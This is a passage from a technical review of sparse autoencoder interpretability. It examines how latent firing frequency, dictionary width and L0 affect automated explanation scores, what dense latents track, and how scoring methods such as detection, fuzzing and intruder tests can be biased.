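| Test and version | Ordinary average | Frequency-weighted average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, binary | 0.880 | 0.801 | −0.079 |
| Fuzzing, continuous | 0.779 | 0.658 | −0.121 |
| Detection, binary | 0.839 | 0.702 | −0.137 |
| Detection, continuous | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0 |

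Weighting by firing frequency lowered three of the four scores, so frequent latents scored worse than average in those cases. The fourth score stayed at 0.670, but this is weak evidence against the trend because a scorer would get 0.667 by answering "yes" to every passage. The binary version still scored higher on this model, but each version had only one training run, and a few very frequent latents could strongly affect the weighted averages.

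Matryoshka dictionaries may be an exception to the downward trend. Peter and Søgaard found that simulation scores averaged 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. The inner latents have to reconstruct activations without the rest, so they probably fire more often. If so, frequent latents can score well when training pushes them toward useful general patterns.

Evidence from a model that predicts protein shapes also suggests that frequent latents are hard to interpret. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used the intruder test with five examples per trial. Their first comparison happened to use latents from a high-frequency band, "where almost no latent is crisply interpretable". They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. A latent passed if at least half of its trials were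 answered correctly, and 17 of the 141 tested did. They give no pass rate for the high band, so the size of the difference is unclear.

These results may not carry over to language models. The dictionary had 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time, so latents fired 12.5% of the time on average, more than 300 times as often as in a dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. A latent that fired that often in a language model would count as dense. The test also mostly measured whether a latent responded to one type of amino acid. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the language model's 34.3%. A coherent latent that responded to a protein's structure could easily have failed. For comparison, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* found that a third of language-model latents scored above 80% on a similar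 test.

A dense latent with a low score may still be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies several kinds of dense latents with recognizable roles, including some that track sentences or paragraphs.

### Latents that almost never fire

In an early dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found that the latents formed two clusters by firing frequency. They could interpret almost all of the latents in the more frequent cluster and almost none in the ultra-low-frequency one, so rarer latents are not always easier to explain.

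Later studies provide little evidence about latents that rarely fire because most scoring methods exclude them. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses 140 active passages per latent to write and test its description. To supply these from a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent has to fire at least once every 71,000 tokens on average, or more often if several activations fall in the same passage. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would supply about ten.

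Other studies exclude rare latents in different ways. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses the SAEBench method, drops any latent that has no activations left after its strongest examples are set aside, because the other part of the test needs separate examples. Smith and colleagues note that their team's earlier studies also used a minimum frequency. Jedryszek and Crook required a latent to fire in at least ten proteins and also discarded the densest latents.

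These exclusions could exaggerate the benefit of a wider dictionary. In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, about 10% of the narrower dictionary's latents and 30% of the wider one's fired fewer than 200 times. Suppose that the median detection scores of 0.70 and 0.74 describe only the remaining latents, and treat these medians as means. If the excluded latents would average $u$, the two dictionaries have the same overall score when

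$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1u = 0.7 \times 0.74 + 0.3u$$

which gives $u = 0.56$. The wider dictionary keeps its advantage if its rare latents score better than that, and loses it if they score worse. Since random guessing gives 0.5, the advantage would disappear only if rare latents were almost impossible to describe. That seems unlikely for a latent that fires 150 times on a particular phrase. It is more plausible for one that never fires in the sample, as was the case for half of the rare latents in the wider dictionary.

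Scores therefore probably rise and then fall as firing frequency increases. They decline with frequency across the range that studies normally measure, but at least some of the very rarest latents also score low. Nobody can yet locate the peak confidently, because the minimum number of examples required to score a latent excludes many rare ones.

### Does frequency explain the effects of width and L0?

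Since less frequent latents generally score higher, width and L0 might affect scores only by changing how many latents fall in each frequency range. To test this, researchers could divide latents into frequency bands, such as 0.01% to 0.03% of tokens, and compare latents in the same band across dictionaries. If a share $p_b$ of a dictionary's latents fall in band $b$ and have an average score of $s_b$, the dictionary's average is

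$$S = \sum_b p_b\, s_b$$

If firing frequency alone explains why average scores differ between dictionaries, equally frequent latents will have the same average score in every dictionary, and only the share of latents at each frequency will differ. For example, suppose that half of a narrow dictionary's latents are in a rare band that averages 0.80 and half are in a common band that averages 0.70, so the overall average is 0.75. If 80% of a wider dictionary's latents are in the rare band, its average would be 0.78 if only frequency mattered. If its actual average were 0.74, latents in at least one band would have to score lower on average than those in the same band of the narrow dictionary.

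The test would need the same language model, text and scoring method for every dictionary. If scores vary as much as they did for Gemma 2 9B, scoring about 500 latents per band in each dictionary would give a standard error of 0.01 for the difference in mean score between two dictionaries. Dense latents would be harder to compare. With only 78 in each dictionary, the standard error would be about 0.026 even if researchers scored them all.

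Smith and colleagues came close to this test by plotting scores against frequency at several L0 levels, and they found that scores fall with frequency at each level. However, they grouped latents by frequency rank within each dictionary rather than by absolute frequency, so their results don't show whether equally frequent latents score the same at different L0 values. The most frequent tenth of latents at an L0 of 100 probably fires more often than the most frequent tenth at an L0 of 20. All of their dictionaries also had the same width.

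Even without the full test, dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, almost certainly can't explain the effect of L0 alone. Firing frequencies sum to L0, so in a dictionary of $n$ latents the dense share can be at most $10 \times L0/n$. For Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU dictionary, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 163, that limit is 10%. Reducing L0 to 84 raised the average score by 0.047. Even if the dictionary had that many dense latents and the reduction removed them all, they would have to score 0.47 lower than the rest to account for the gain. Real dictionaries usually have far fewer dense latents, so most of the gain must have come from ordinary ones. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, for example, the limit at an L0 of 100 is 0.76%, and fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense.

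Raising L0 also does not necessarily increase every latent's firing frequency by the same factor. In Cunningham and Conerly's two TopK dictionaries, L0 differed by a factor of 2.5, while the number of latents firing more than 1% of the time differed by a factor of almost five. If extra activations go mainly to latents that are already frequent, a higher L0 could leave the typical latent almost unchanged. This would fit Smith and colleagues' results, in which frequency-weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all dictionaries, but ordinary averages showed no clear pattern. Ordinary averages did fall clearly in SAEBench and in Ghosh and colleagues' results, but these covered narrower dictionaries and a much larger range of L0, where even typical latents would fire considerably more often.

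In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, detection scores rose by about 0.014 each time the mean firing frequency halved, and frequency could plausibly explain the whole effect of width. Halving L0 on Gemma 2 2B produced a larger gain of 0.035. If frequency had the same effect in both settings, it would account for about 40% of that gain. This is only a rough estimate because the models and tests differ, but it agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' results, in which rarer latents did not raise the average score unless L0 also fell.

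## Do dense latents carry signals that a short description misses?

Many dense latents seem to carry signals that a short description misses, although researchers have explained fewer than half of all dense latents even in the model they have studied most closely. Dense latents may score poorly because they are by-products of training, in which case a better training method should remove them. Or they may record information that the language model needs on most tokens, such as the token's position in its sentence. A description written from a few short passages could miss such a signal even if the latent represented it perfectly.

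### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of what the activations contain. They used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a TopK dictionary and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from the model's activations everything that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents' directions.
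3. Train a new dictionary on what remains.
4. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The new dictionary had almost no dense latents when the dense latents' directions were removed, at widths of both 16,384 and 32,768. Removing the other latents' directions did not have this effect. The number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps and did not fall afterwards, so they are not a sign of unfinished training.

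This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations. The comparison could be stricter, because it matched the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation removed. Dense latents are active so often that their directions probably hold far more of the variation than those of the same number of ordinary latents. The experiment also can't show what the directions represent, because many sparse features sharing a few directions could produce dense latents that disappear when those directions are removed.

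An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that training runs with different random starting weights produce different dense latents that span much the same subspace. The subspace therefore seems to be a property of the language model, but the latents' directions within it depend on the training run. This could make individual dense latents hard to describe even if the underlying signals are simple. Dense latents are often active together, so training does little to separate the signals into different latents, and one latent may combine sentence position with paragraph position.

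### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Most very dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ with those of every other latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A latent scores close to 1 if both its directions are nearly opposite to another latent's, because both cosines are then close to −1. A near-duplicate would also score close to 1, but all the high scores came from opposites. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also scored high in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

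The pairs arise because a latent's value can't be negative, so each latent can move the reconstruction in only one direction along its line. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyzes the simplest case, in which all the data lie on one line. In that case, a variable gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and two with opposite directions if it is active more often.

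To see why, suppose that a signal is 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. The decoder's constant term can start the reconstruction at any value. If it starts at 0, one latent has to fire on 70% of tokens, and the average L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.0$. If it starts at 1, one latent adds 1 on 30% of tokens and its opposite subtracts 1 on another 30%, so the penalty is 0.6. For an accurate reconstruction of a signal $t$ with the constant at $b$, the penalty is the average distance $\mathbb{E}|t - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median. A signal that is 0 on most tokens has a median of 0 and needs no second latent.

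Dorrell's analysis assumes an L1 penalty, while Sun and colleagues found the pairs in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. But in this example the average number of active latents also falls, from 0.7 to 0.6, so a limit on L0 would favor the pair too.

A single latent can represent two features that point in opposite directions if it can take negative values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this on synthetic data with $k$ pairs of opposed features. An ordinary dictionary needed $2k$ latents, while a dictionary with signed latents needed $k$.

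The split makes descriptions harder to write because the explainer model is given one latent at a time and has to describe half of a graded signal without the other half. The point where one latent stops firing and the other starts may depend on the median of the training data and have no meaning in the text.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for recognizable signals in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. They identified six kinds of dense latent, using an automatic test for each.

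| Kind of latent | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context binding | Whichever topic is current in this particular text | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Entropy regulation | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies where it hardly affects token scores |
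| Initial letter | The first letter of possible next tokens | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75 |
| First principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The position latents are the easiest to understand. Sun and colleagues measured how far each activation extended along a latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and compared this with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph appear mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted purely for formatting, so these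 latents seem to track real paragraph boundaries. Position information has an obvious use, since predicting a period requires tracking the distance from the start of the sentence.

A description based on marked passages is likely to miss that a latent depends on position, because the tokens it fires on need not share a word or a subject. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer 32-token passages, which might contain the start of a sentence but can't show that a token is the 700th in its document. They expected their method to do badly on latents that depend on longer contexts, and left those latents for later work.

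The apparent meaning of context-binding latents changes from one text to another. In layer 12, latent 7541 fired on facts about a casino in one text and on healthcare in another. Its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer in the first text and on a press conference in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot that records which of a text's main ideas is active.

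In one test, Gemma 2 2B continued a text of at least 400 tokens three times, once normally and once with its activations pushed toward each latent of a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each continuation was more like the passages in that text where the first latent fired or those where the second did. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the verdicts that changed under steering moved toward the steered latent, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the 11 pairs that did best, Gemini called the comparison unclear in 2% to 5% of cases, but in 53% to 80% when the firing passages came from other texts.

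Descriptions of these latents fail in a similar way. An explainer given five firing passages from a single text described latent 7541 as references to the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, but when the five passages came from different texts, it produced "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Standard pipelines sample passages from across a large collection of text, so they will usually yield vague descriptions. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latent has one abstract meaning that nobody has recognized. But the steered continuations returned to specific ideas from the text, which is easier to explain if the latent's meaning depends on the context.

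Entropy-regulating latents affect the model's confidence by changing its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. Some directions in the final activation vector have almost no direct effect on the tokens' scores, but they can still affect confidence because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before computing the scores.

Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 3 and a perpendicular part with no direct effect on token scores has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, and a gap of 1.2 between the scores of two candidate tokens would grow to 2.0. If these were the only candidates, the probability of the higher-scoring token would rise from 77% to 88%. Increasing the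 perpendicular part therefore makes the model's prediction less certain without favoring any token.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of the latents had more than a fifth of their encoder direction among the ten directions that affect scores least. Three-quarters of those latents were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents at that layer. Removing one pair, 13748 and 14325, lowered the model's entropy, but much less when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. Removing others in the group had a negligible effect, so they may do something else.

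A latent that tracks the model's uncertainty can fire in any kind of text, so the passages where it fires have no obvious topic or wording in common. Listing the tokens it promotes doesn't help either, since these are mostly obscure tokens that the model rarely saw in training. "The model is unsure what comes next" might be an accurate description, but the explainer has no access to the model's predictions, and a scorer would have to guess them.

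These results do not show that every dense latent is meaningful. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds for illustration, and some are loose. A rank correlation of 0.4, for example, leaves 84% of the variation in ranks unexplained. They did most of the classification at only one width and L0. The latents that match the first principal component remain hard to interpret, although changing the width or L0 did not remove them.

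### Dense latents with simple descriptions

Some dense latents have short descriptions that work well. For many of those in early layers, whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score of about 0.8. The score is the average of the accuracy on firing and non-firing tokens, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Josh Batson describe the ten densest latents in a transcoder with 30 million latents, trained on a version of Claude Haiku. They found plausible interpretations for six, including latents that responded to content words, newlines, commas, places where a sentence was unlikely to end, and possible ends of sentences or clauses. They had expected such a wide dictionary to split dense latents into sparser ones. Because these ten had not split, they suspected that all of them had an interpretable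 role, but informal inspection of ten latents is not enough to establish that.

They found no opposed pairs in the transcoder. Even the two latents about sentence endings, which have nearly opposite meanings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This need not contradict the results from sparse autoencoders, where two latents that reconstruct opposite ends of a line must point in opposite directions. A transcoder's latents represent computations, and two computations that respond to opposite conditions need not have opposite effects.

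Whether a latent is dense also depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. If such a latent fires on 20% of Finnish tokens, and Finnish makes up 1% of a mixed sample, it may fire on only 0.2% of the sample. "Finnish text" would be a good description of the latent whether its density is measured on Finnish alone or on the mixed sample.

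### Training a dictionary to avoid dense latents

Researchers at Google DeepMind started from the other explanation and tried to train dense latents away. Rajamanoharan worked on both this project and the study by Sun and colleagues. The 2025 progress report by Smith and colleagues includes a note titled "Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs", which adds a squared term to the usual L0 penalty. In terms of the firing frequencies $f_i$, the new penalty has the form

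$$\lambda \sum_i \left(f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more than before, while one that fires on half of all tokens costs six times as much. They decided against using the squared term alone because it would barely penalize rare latents. For a given mean frequency, it would push all latents toward firing equally often and so remove the rare ones as well as the dense ones.

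In Smith and colleagues' Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents and had little effect on the rest of the firing-frequency distribution. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU training but still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries. Unweighted average explanation scores did not clearly improve. Frequency-weighted scores, which give dense latents more influence, tended to be higher than for ordinary JumpReLU. At high L0, these weighted scores even rose as more latents became active, which the researchers could not explain.

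It's unclear whether the new latents are better or merely rarer. Splitting a dense latent can lower the penalty even if the pieces are no easier to understand. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 2.0 before multiplying by $\lambda$, while eight latents that each fire on 5% have a total penalty of 0.6. Smith and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the latents are only rarer. If that were the full explanation, however, frequency-weighted scores should not have improved, because eight equally obscure pieces would have the same total weight as the original. Either the pieces were easier to describe or the dictionary had stopped representing part of the signal.

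A reader of the note objected that dense latents could be the natural directions of a signal that is always present, and that splitting them could raise explanation scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. For example, "the first three words of a sentence" is easier to recognize than a latent that measures position in the sentence, but the model may use the continuous measure. The researchers agreed that this was plausible but defended the penalty as a proof of concept, arguing that an improvised training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what matters. The reader replied that explanation scores do not reliably measure what matters.

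Google DeepMind later used a similar penalty in a large public release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents firing on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable. These results are compatible with the retraining experiment of Sun and colleagues, because a dense signal can exist in the activations even if the penalty forces the dictionary to split it across several latents or leave some of it out.

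### Describing a latent by its effect

Another option is to keep the latent and describe its effect on the model's output, which can be easier than describing where it fires. For example, one initial-letter latent at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. A word starting with R could follow almost anything, so the passages where the latent fires may look unrelated, but one short sentence can describe its effect. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense initial-letter latents at layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents there. More specific ones, such as a latent for words starting with "br", fire on only 0.6% of tokens.

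Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test descriptions of this kind. They let the language model write text normally and again while changing the latent's value. A scorer model then estimates how probable the description $z$ is after reading each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A score of 3 means that, on a geometric average, the description is about 20 times as probable after the changed text. A strong enough change could make any latent look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat one word, so scores can be compared only between changes that shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

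In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. So some latents that seem hard to interpret from the text that activates them have a recognizable effect on the output. But Paulo and colleagues did not select latents by firing frequency, so their sample probably contained hardly any dense ones. They also report results for only one late layer, where latents that control the output are probably more common than in early layers.

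Intervention scoring would probably help with only some kinds of dense latent. It should suit initial-letter latents, whose effect is similar in every text. Entropy-regulating latents would be harder because they change the model's confidence rather than its subject matter. Context-binding latents would score poorly if one description had to cover every text, since steering the same latent makes the model write about a casino in one text and healthcare in another.

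### How to tell a dense signal from a blend

Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained dense latents are noisy blends of sparse features, but they leave open how to distinguish these blends from truly dense features. A blend can easily look dense. If 50 independent features each fire on 1% of tokens and all push the activations partly in the same direction, at least one will be active on $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of tokens.

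A first step would be to list the sparse features that might make up the blend, for example with the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues, which splits latents into more basic units. A latent whose direction is similar to those of many sparse features isn't necessarily a blend, however, because a real position signal could overlap with them too.

The more informative test would use only tokens on which none of the listed features is active, about 61% of tokens in this example. Activations on those tokens should hardly vary along the latent's direction if it is a blend of the listed features, but should keep changing as the sentence goes on if it records sentence position. Variation could also remain because the list is incomplete, so the researchers would then have to change the activations along that direction and observe the effect. If the latent records position, moving them toward "late in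 the sentence" should steadily raise the probability of a period in unrelated texts, whereas a blend should have small effects that differ from text to text.

Individual dense latents differ between training runs, so this test should cover the whole dense subspace, not just the directions that one dictionary learned. Researchers could first try it on synthetic activations with known dense signals and known blends, to measure how often it misclassifies one as the other.

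## How much of the effect comes from the scoring method?

Rare latents can get higher explanation scores even when their descriptions are no better. In SAEBench's detection test, a latent that fires more often is active in more of the test passages, which changes how easy it is to guess which ones activate it. In most detection tests, a description that is too broad also loses fewer points when the latent is rare. This second bias is large enough to account for the small rise in detection scores with width. The effect of L0 is much harder to explain this way.

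### How firing frequency changes SAEBench's test

Karvonen and colleagues test each description on 14 passages. Two are those where the latent fires most strongly, two are drawn at random with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The text consists of 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens would fire at least once in a random sequence with probability $1 - (1-f)^{128}$. This is 12% for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, 72% at 1%, and almost 100% at 10%. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a version of the test with passages of only 21 tokens, which makes these probabilities lower. The table shows the score a scorer would get by giving the same answer to all 14 passages, if a passage counts as active whenever the latent fires in it.

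| Firing frequency | Active random passages, 128 tokens | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Active random passages, 21 tokens | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 2.1% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Always answering "no" scores well for a rare latent, and a description as empty as "fires in most text" would score almost perfectly for a dense one. The test therefore favors very rare and very dense latents, and guessing helps least when the latent is active in about half of the passages. With 21-token passages, that happens at a firing frequency of about 1.7%. Because real activations cluster, these effects would appear at somewhat higher frequencies in practice.

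The SAEBench paper calls the random passages controls but does not specify how to label one in which the latent fires. If controls always counted as inactive, scores would be heavily biased against frequent latents. With 21-token passages, a perfect description would score 0.99 for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, 0.86 at 1% and 0.36 at 10%. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* labels passages by whether the latent fires, so the table probably describes SAEBench correctly.

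Part of the rise in SAEBench scores with width could come from the changing mix of passages, even with correct labels. At an L0 of 80, the mean firing frequency is 2.0% in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 0.12% in one of 65,536. For a latent with the mean frequency, a scorer that always answered "no" to 21-token passages would score 0.47 in the narrow dictionary and 0.70 in the wide one. Real scorers read the descriptions, but one that tends to answer "no" when a description is vague would get some of this increase.

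Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem by using a balanced test of 100 active and 100 inactive passages. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 active and 20 inactive passages, and corrected for the imbalance by averaging the two groups' accuracies. The same correction would work for SAEBench, except for latents that fire in all 14 passages. The median detection score for Gemma 2 9B still rose by 0.04 in the balanced test as dictionary width increased, so the mix of passages can't explain that increase.

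### Why broad descriptions of rare latents score well

A balanced test can still be too easy, because random text rarely resembles the contexts in which a specific latent fires. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop". If "stop" occurs once in 5,000 tokens and the latent fires on a fifth of those occurrences, the description "the word stop" is wrong about four occurrences out of five, but the error would rarely affect a score based on random text because the word seldom appears there.

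However, 100 inactive passages of 32 tokens would contain only about 0.5 other uses of "stop" on average, so a scorer that followed the description exactly would get about 199.5 out of 200 passages right. SAEBench's ten random passages would be even less likely to reveal the mistake, because at 21 tokens each they would include another use of "stop" in only about one test in 30.

To see how quickly this problem grows as latents become rarer, suppose a wider dictionary splits a broad latent into ten equally common ones, and the explainer gives all ten the broad latent's description. Each description is then correct for only a tenth of the tokens it covers. The table shows how such a description would score on a balanced detection test with 32-token passages, if latents fire independently on each token and the scorer applies the description perfectly.

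| Frequency of the broad latent | Frequency of each specific latent | Inactive passages that match the description | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 95% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.00 |

The descriptions are equally wrong in every row, but the score rises from near chance to nearly perfect as the latents become rarer.

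A description ten times too broad would score about 0.75 in the narrower of the two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries and 0.95 in the wider one, given their mean firing frequencies. If a fifth of the descriptions at both widths were this broad, the average score would rise by 0.04 from the narrower to the wider dictionary even if the descriptions were no better, which is as large as the actual rise in the median. Nobody has measured how many descriptions are this broad, so the calculation shows only that the bias could be large enough to explain the rise.

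Fuzzing should be much less affected. Its wrong cases mark random tokens, and the scorer is told to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the description. In the same example, a random token would fit the broad description about 2.1% of the time at the narrower width and 0.3% at the wider one. Fuzzing would therefore miss the error at both widths, and the score would rise by less than 0.01. The actual median rose by 0.03, so easy negatives probably don't explain most of the increase on fuzzing.

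This argument assumes that the scorer recognizes wrongly marked tokens. EleutherAI found in its 2024 experiments that scorers did very badly at this, even though the tokens were marked at random. Wrongly marked tokens may also be more likely to fit a broad description if they come from passages about the latent's usual subject.

Simulation can hide broad descriptions too. Suppose that a latent is either on or off, with frequency $f$, and that its description covers every firing but applies to a larger share $g$ of tokens. The correlation between the two across ordinary text is

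$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-g)}{g(1-f)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{g}}$$

For the "stop" latent, the correlation is about 0.45. But a simulation test uses only a few fragments, and at least half of them usually contain strong activations. If none of the fragments includes another use of "stop", the correlation could be close to 1. EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall for this reason.

A detection score is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a description of a rare latent would cause in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer accepts 86% of active passages and 4% of inactive ones, for a balanced score of 0.91. If the latent fires on 1% of tokens, about 27% of all 32-token passages are active, and 89% of the accepted passages contain a firing. If it fires on 0.03% of tokens, fewer than 1% of passages are active, and only 17% of the accepted ones contain a firing. Someone using a description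 of the rarer latent to search for its contexts would mostly find the wrong text, even though the score is the same in both cases.

### Latents that are too rare to score

Excluding rare latents could also favor wide dictionaries. In the wider Gemma dictionary, 30% of latents fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 10% in the narrower one. Excluding them would leave about 92,000 latents to score in the wider dictionary and 15,000 in the narrower one, which is about a sixfold difference instead of eightfold.

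The excluded latents would have to average below about 0.56 on detection to cancel the wider dictionary's advantage. A comparison of two text samples gives some reason to think many of them would score higher. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their usual web text with text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share of latents that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%, so more latents had enough examples to be scored. The median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76, and the lower quartile rose from 0.63 to 0.67. If the added latents had been almost impossible to describe, scores should have fallen, especially near the bottom of the range. This evidence is indirect because the text changed along with the set of latents scored.

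Some latents also appear dead only because the sequences are short. In the wider dictionary, 15% of latents never fired on 256-token sequences, but only 5% never fired on the 1,024-token sequences used in training. Latents that need a long context to fire may be hard to describe from short passages, so a sample that leaves them out could overestimate the average score.

SAEBench uses a fifth as much text, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 20 times in its sample. Because SAEBench doesn't score dead latents, a dictionary in which half of the latents never fire could score as well as one in which all of them fire. Researchers who report explanation scores should therefore report how many latents they could not score.

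### Harder negatives

EleutherAI replaced the random inactive passages with ones that resemble the latent's own contexts. For each latent, it used the passages that most strongly activated the ten other latents with the most similar decoder directions. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, then rose again when the passages came from less similar latents.

The descriptions clearly failed to distinguish these latents, but the test probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Similar latents often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI did not remove passages that also activated the latent under test. A scorer could correctly say that the latent fires in such a passage and be marked wrong.

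EleutherAI did not compare dictionaries of different widths or L0 values in this way, and doing so would require changes to the method. A latent's ten nearest neighbors are likely to be more similar to it in a wider dictionary, which would make the test harder. Scores might then fall with width even if the descriptions were just as precise. Choosing negatives based on the text, such as other uses of the same word, would make the difficulty easier to compare across dictionaries.

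Another approach is to ask a language model to write passages that fit a description, then check whether the latent fires on them. EleutherAI tried this with 300 descriptions and ten passages for each. For a significant share of the descriptions, none of the passages activated the latent. The model's writing could have caused some of these failures. The test can also miss errors in a description. For example, if a latent fires only on "don't stop" but is described as "the word stop", the model might write only sentences containing "don't stop", and the description would pass.

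The best evidence that the trends hold with harder negatives comes from Gao and colleagues' token patterns for GPT-2 small, which generally worked better in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their precision measure penalizes a pattern that matches every "stop" when the latent fires on only some of them. But the patterns are very simple, and the team could hardly see a trend when they used written descriptions instead.

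A similar test for written descriptions would take fairly little work. Researchers could search ordinary text for passages that match a description, run the autoencoder on them, and count how often the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues already use a small embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, to rank passages by their similarity to a description. If a description's true precision were 10%, checking 100 matching passages would estimate it with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish a precise description of a rare latent from one that is ten times too broad.

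### Tests without written descriptions

Intruder detection doesn't use written descriptions, but most intruders are also easy negatives. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, four passages activate the latent at levels within the same tenth of its range, and the intruder activates some other latent but not this one. For the "stop" latent, four passages containing "don't stop" might appear beside one about chemistry. A judge could find the intruder without noticing that "don't" matters.

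The test seems to measure something that people recognize. On 56 latents from dictionaries for the small model SmolLM2-135M, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. The language-model scores had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection. With only 56 latents, the 95% interval for the correlation with detection is about 0.39 to 0.74, so the two tests could easily give different results for an effect as small as that of width.

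Intruder detection can also include rarer latents, because it needs at least 40 active passages (four from each tenth of the activation range), compared with 140 for the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. But every dictionary in the study had 32 active latents per token, and the study did not compare widths or firing frequencies, so it can't show whether any of the trends would hold under this scoring method.

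In Jedryszek and Crook's study of a protein model, the judge did worse when intruders were harder to distinguish from the genuine passages. In 150 trials, the most often highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the genuine passages. The judge found the intruder in 15% of these trials, which is no better than guessing, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same latents. There is therefore no sign that the judge could use any pattern beyond the type of amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching intruders in this way to test whether a latent responds to context.

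They also found that small details of an intruder test can have large effects:

- Raising the limit on the judge's answers from 16 to 512 tokens increased its accuracy from 0.17 to 0.97 on 20 latents with known amino acids.
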